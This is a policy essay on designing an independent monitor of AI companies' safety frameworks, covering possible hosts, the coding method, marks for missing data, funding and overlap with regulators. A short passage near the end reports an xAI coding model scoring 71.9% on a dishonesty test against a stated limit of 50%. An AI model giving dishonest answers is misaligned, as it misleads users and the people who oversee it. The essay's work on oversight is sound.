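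Political pressure could have a similar effect. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former negotiator for developing countries, argues that scientific bodies of this kind lose authority unless they keep both their scientific credibility and political legitimacy. Ranking American companies against Chinese ones would quickly test that balance. Salvaggio (2026) already complains in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it. The September brief partly answers this complaint by examining an incident at one named company.

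### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older and narrower. The British government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it after the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and an interim version came out in May 2024, according to the UK Government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. The first full report followed in January 2025, two shorter updates came out that October and November, and the second full report was published in February 2026.

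In the November update, Bengio and colleagues reported that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, and described what the frameworks had in common and where they fell short. In the February report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that had published or updated a framework during 2025 and noted that most risk management was still voluntary. They had also narrowed the report to risks from the most capable systems, which are the main subject of frameworks, whereas the UN panel also has to cover farming, schools and child safety.

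Companies see the report before publication. The February edition lists 18 industry reviewers, including eight of the twelve companies with frameworks: Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and OpenAI. The writers decide which comments to accept. A digest could use the same arrangement to correct errors.

The writers have full control of the text and make no policy recommendations. The secretariat is split between Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests companies' models. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI co-wrote that group's assessment of frameworks and leads a chapter of the report, so agreement between the report and the assessment is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources would be. Bengio also has a large role in both the report and the UN panel, which he co-chairs.

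### Six possible hosts

| | Mandate | Access to companies | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | The G7 asked it to find ways to monitor a voluntary code | Companies fill in its questionnaire | Answers to member governments and avoids ranking | First digest seven months after the questionnaire opened |
| UN scientific panel | Summarise research without prescribing policy | No special access | Members take no instructions, but one works for a developer | First report in about four months |
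| International AI Safety Report | Summarise evidence on risks from the most capable AI | Companies review drafts | Writers control the text, with a government institute in the secretariat | A full report about once a year, with updates |
| Network of government AI institutes | Depends on each government | Some institutes test models before release | Part of governments | Probably quick on one model, slow on joint judgments |
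| University | Sets its own | Some companies send reports | Free to name companies, but needs grants | Stanford's editions came 7 and 19 months apart |
| Campaign group | Sets its own | Some companies answer surveys | Free to name companies, but has a cause | About three months for the latest Future of Life Institute index |

Government institutes have the best access to models, but that access could make them poor hosts for the monitoring. An institute that needs a company's consent to test its next model has a reason to be lenient when it assesses the company's documents. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also considers the institutes' network one of several forums that are too partial and ad hoc for sustained discussion with developers.

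The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both summarise existing research, so somebody else has to read and code the frameworks first. The OECD could do that, but participants in its Hiroshima reporting framework have objected to being ranked, and the OECD depends on their goodwill.

A university therefore seems the best place to produce the digest, with the official bodies as its readers. A university can name companies without asking 40 experts or dozens of governments to agree, and it has no campaign to run. But grants end and researchers leave, so a second university should hold a full copy of the archive, and funding should cover at least three editions. A campaign group would be the next best choice. The Landmine Monitor's record shows that campaigners can produce figures their opponents use, provided they publish the evidence.

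### One year's work

The cycle below combines methods that existing monitors use, but nobody has proposed it in this form. It starts in January so that the digest appears before the UN meeting in May.

In the first week, the monitor sets the list of companies and publishes the rule it used. Without a rule, a company with a bad result can say that the monitor singled it out. The rule could include every company that signed the Seoul commitments and any other developer with a model near the top of a named public ranking. A company that no longer qualifies stays on the list for one more edition. Since new companies change the averages, the digest should also give results for only the companies that were in the previous edition.

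On February 1, staff save a dated copy of every framework, system card and risk report, along with the pages these link to. Anything published after that date goes in the change log.

Staff then fill in the same template for each company, using only public sources. Each entry contains a question, a quotation with its page number, and the document's version and date, as in the worked entry on pause commitments. About 25 questions would be enough, most of them the same every year. Because staff start from public sources, the digest can cover companies that ignore it, and staff only ask companies for what is missing.

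In March each company gets its completed template and three weeks to correct it. It may point out a missing document, a wrong version or a quotation taken out of context. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar right for audited companies, with safeguards against undue influence on the conclusions. The monitor uses new information from a company only once the company has published it. The templates contain no codes at this stage, so the company cannot argue over them. A company that disagrees with its codes can write a short reply, which the monitor prints beside them.

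Two people then code every entry without seeing each other's work. For twelve companies and 25 questions, that is 600 judgments. At 15 minutes each, the judgments would take 150 hours in total, or about two weeks of full-time work for the pair.

The digest should report how often the coders agreed before they discussed anything. A plain percentage flatters schemes with few codes, because people who guess will often agree. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

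κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of entries on which the coders agreed and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Wang and colleagues' two researchers agreed on 75.6% of their yes-or-no scores for the White House commitments. If each gave a point on 53% of the items, roughly the final average, they would have agreed by chance on 0.53² + 0.47² = 50% of the items. Kappa would then be about (0.756 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.51, only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

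The monitor should calculate agreement between coders for each question as well as overall. If coders keep disagreeing about one question, its wording is probably at fault, and the monitor should leave that question out of the summary until someone has rewritten it. For scales with several steps, such as SaferAI's, a weighted version of kappa counts a disagreement between 25% and 50% as less serious than one between 0% and 90%.

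In late April the monitor publishes the digest with the saved documents, the quotations, both coders' original codes and the companies' replies. For the rest of the year it keeps a public log. Each entry should make clear whether the company changed its text or the monitor corrected a mistake, because METR's two 2025 tallies show how easily readers could confuse the two kinds of change. When a company rewrites a passage, the monitor adds an end date to the old code and has two people code the new text.

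### Marking what is missing

A blank cell could mean that a company has no framework, that it ignored a letter or that it sent its framework to a regulator in confidence. "No answer" describes correspondence, while "no document" and "confidential" describe a document, so a company can have one mark of each kind. The simplest solution is two separate fields:

| Field | Mark | When to use it | What to record |
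|---|---|---|---|
| Document | No document | A search found nothing public, and nothing suggests a private text | Date and places searched |
| Document | Confidential | A regulator, a law or a signed code indicates a text that the public can't read | The basis for thinking so, and who can read it |
| Document | Not addressed | A public text exists but doesn't cover the question | Version and pages read |
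| Answer | No answer | The company was asked directly and missed the deadline | Dates of the letter and the reminder |
| Answer | Declined | The company refused to answer | Its reason, in its own words |

DeepSeek and Mistral both got an F for frameworks in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, and neither returned the survey, but the body would mark them differently. DeepSeek would get "no document" and "no answer". Mistral would also get "no answer", but its other mark would be "confidential, not confirmed" because it signed the EU's Code of Practice. The body could then report in its summary that five of the nine companies in the index publish a framework and that a sixth probably has one that only officials can read.

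"Confidential" needs a strict test, since any company could claim to have an excellent unpublished framework. If the company's word is the only evidence, the entry should read "claimed by the company". The marks also need different colours on any map or chart, unlike the single grey on the Arms Trade Treaty Monitor's map.

### Describing or grading

Grades attract attention, and the research on trafficking reports suggests that a clear failing mark influences governments more than mild criticism does. A description that names nobody, like the OECD's digest, puts little pressure on any single company. But a grade depends on weights that few readers share, and a company can dispute the weights instead of answering the criticism.

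A monitor can get some of the benefit of grades without a total score. It could choose a few plain requirements, such as publishing a framework and naming who can block a release, and list the companies that fail each one. The rest of the digest would only describe the frameworks. Anyone who wants a ranking could calculate one from the published codes, and organisations with different priorities could reach different rankings.

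### Annual or continuous

Bengio's team issued the first update to their annual report in October 2025, explaining that AI was moving too fast for one report a year. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl still wanted the updates to meet the full report's standards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that the UN panel's working groups publish every six months, with extra reports on urgent subjects, and that a committee build the annual report from these.

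Continuous coding would be even more current, but every edit would need two coders and a letter to the company. Much of that effort would go into trivial changes, like the new links that an automated tracker reported on OpenAI's framework page. An annual digest also gives journalists a date to plan for and lets readers compare all companies as of the same date. An annual digest with a daily log is the better compromise, as long as the monitor writes a short note within a week or two when a company drops a major commitment.

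### Accepting confidential material

Brundage and colleagues make a good case for reading private documents. They point out that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows the exact conditions of a test or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. Many of the missing details are legitimately secret, so publishing more won't solve the problem by itself.

But the same paper explains why a small monitor should refuse such access. Developers usually grant it under private contracts, and they can influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the public learns. A monitor that signed such a contract might discover a broken promise and be unable to report it. Readers also couldn't check its entries against the sources, and that checking is the main protection against the monitor's mistakes. Confidential evidence belongs in audits and compliance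 reviews, where the reviewer has rules for handling it. A monitor can record that a review took place, who did it and what the company allowed them to publish.

### Taking company money

Developers can easily afford a digest, and they benefit if one good template replaces several questionnaires. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies to join philanthropists, investors and insurers in paying for public analysis of how good AI audits are. A shared fund like this would dilute the influence of any one company.

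It would not remove the industry's shared interest in a lenient monitor, though, and critics would bring up the money whenever a company did well. The sums are too small to justify these problems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI acknowledges support from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, and lists no AI developer among its donors. A digest could be funded in the same way.

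Refusing company money doesn't guarantee independence. Foundations have opinions about AI, donors may own shares in developers, and staff may hope to work for one. The monitor should publish every donation and its staff's financial interests. Capping any one donor's share of the budget, perhaps at a third, would make it easier to withstand the loss of a donor who objects to a finding. The monitor should also refuse to advise the companies it assesses, because an adviser may have to score its own suggestions, as SaferAI did with G42.

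### Overlap with regulators

Regulators in Europe and three American states receive, or will soon receive, documents that no outsider can read. Having a body with less information also review the same companies may seem wasteful.

However, each of these officials checks companies against their own jurisdiction's law, and much of what they receive stays confidential. Most other countries have nobody who can do this work. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, even many rich countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A legislator in Kenya or Chile can't demand the EU AI Office's files but can use a public digest. If a regulator starts publishing its own dated comparison of frameworks, the monitor should link to it and drop the questions it covers.

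Governments may also create a stronger body. In September 2026, twenty-two countries adopted a declaration on keeping AI under human control. It called on states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross capability thresholds, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports. In October, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, proposed a body to set standards for isolating advanced models and to publish serious safety incidents, because they consider voluntary commitments inadequate. Infostart's *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (2026) adds that the computer scientist Yann LeCun did not sign and that he blames the recent incidents mainly on engineering mistakes.

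Either institution would have authority that a monitor lacks, and a public register of incidents would make part of the monitor's log unnecessary. Neither institution exists yet. A tested template and several years of archived frameworks would help whoever had to build one.

The objection is stronger in relation to other monitors. METR, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute read much the same documents, and companies also get requests for information from the institute, the OECD and Stanford. A new monitor that sent out another form would add to this duplication, so it should begin by offering the others a shared archive and asking companies only for information the archive lacks.

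### Credit for empty promises

A neutral digest can make a weak framework look respectable. The OECD's announcement of its first digest had a similar problem, since it presented companies' own accounts as fact. The UN panel warns more generally that governance may become symbolic if nobody measures its effects.

Disclaimers don't help much, because few people read them. Splitting each entry into three columns would be better, with one for what the company promised, one for what it says it has done and one for what someone outside the company has confirmed. For xAI, the first column would show a limit of 50% on dishonest answers, and the second would show the company's argument that the limit did not cover a coding model. The third would show the test result of 71.9%, with its source.

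For many promises, there would be nothing to report in the last column. If a company says it tightened its internal security, for example, the entry should read "can't be checked from outside". The digest could count these entries for each company to show readers how much of its framework they have to take on trust. A company could still advertise that it appears in the digest, but journalists could print the count next to that claim.
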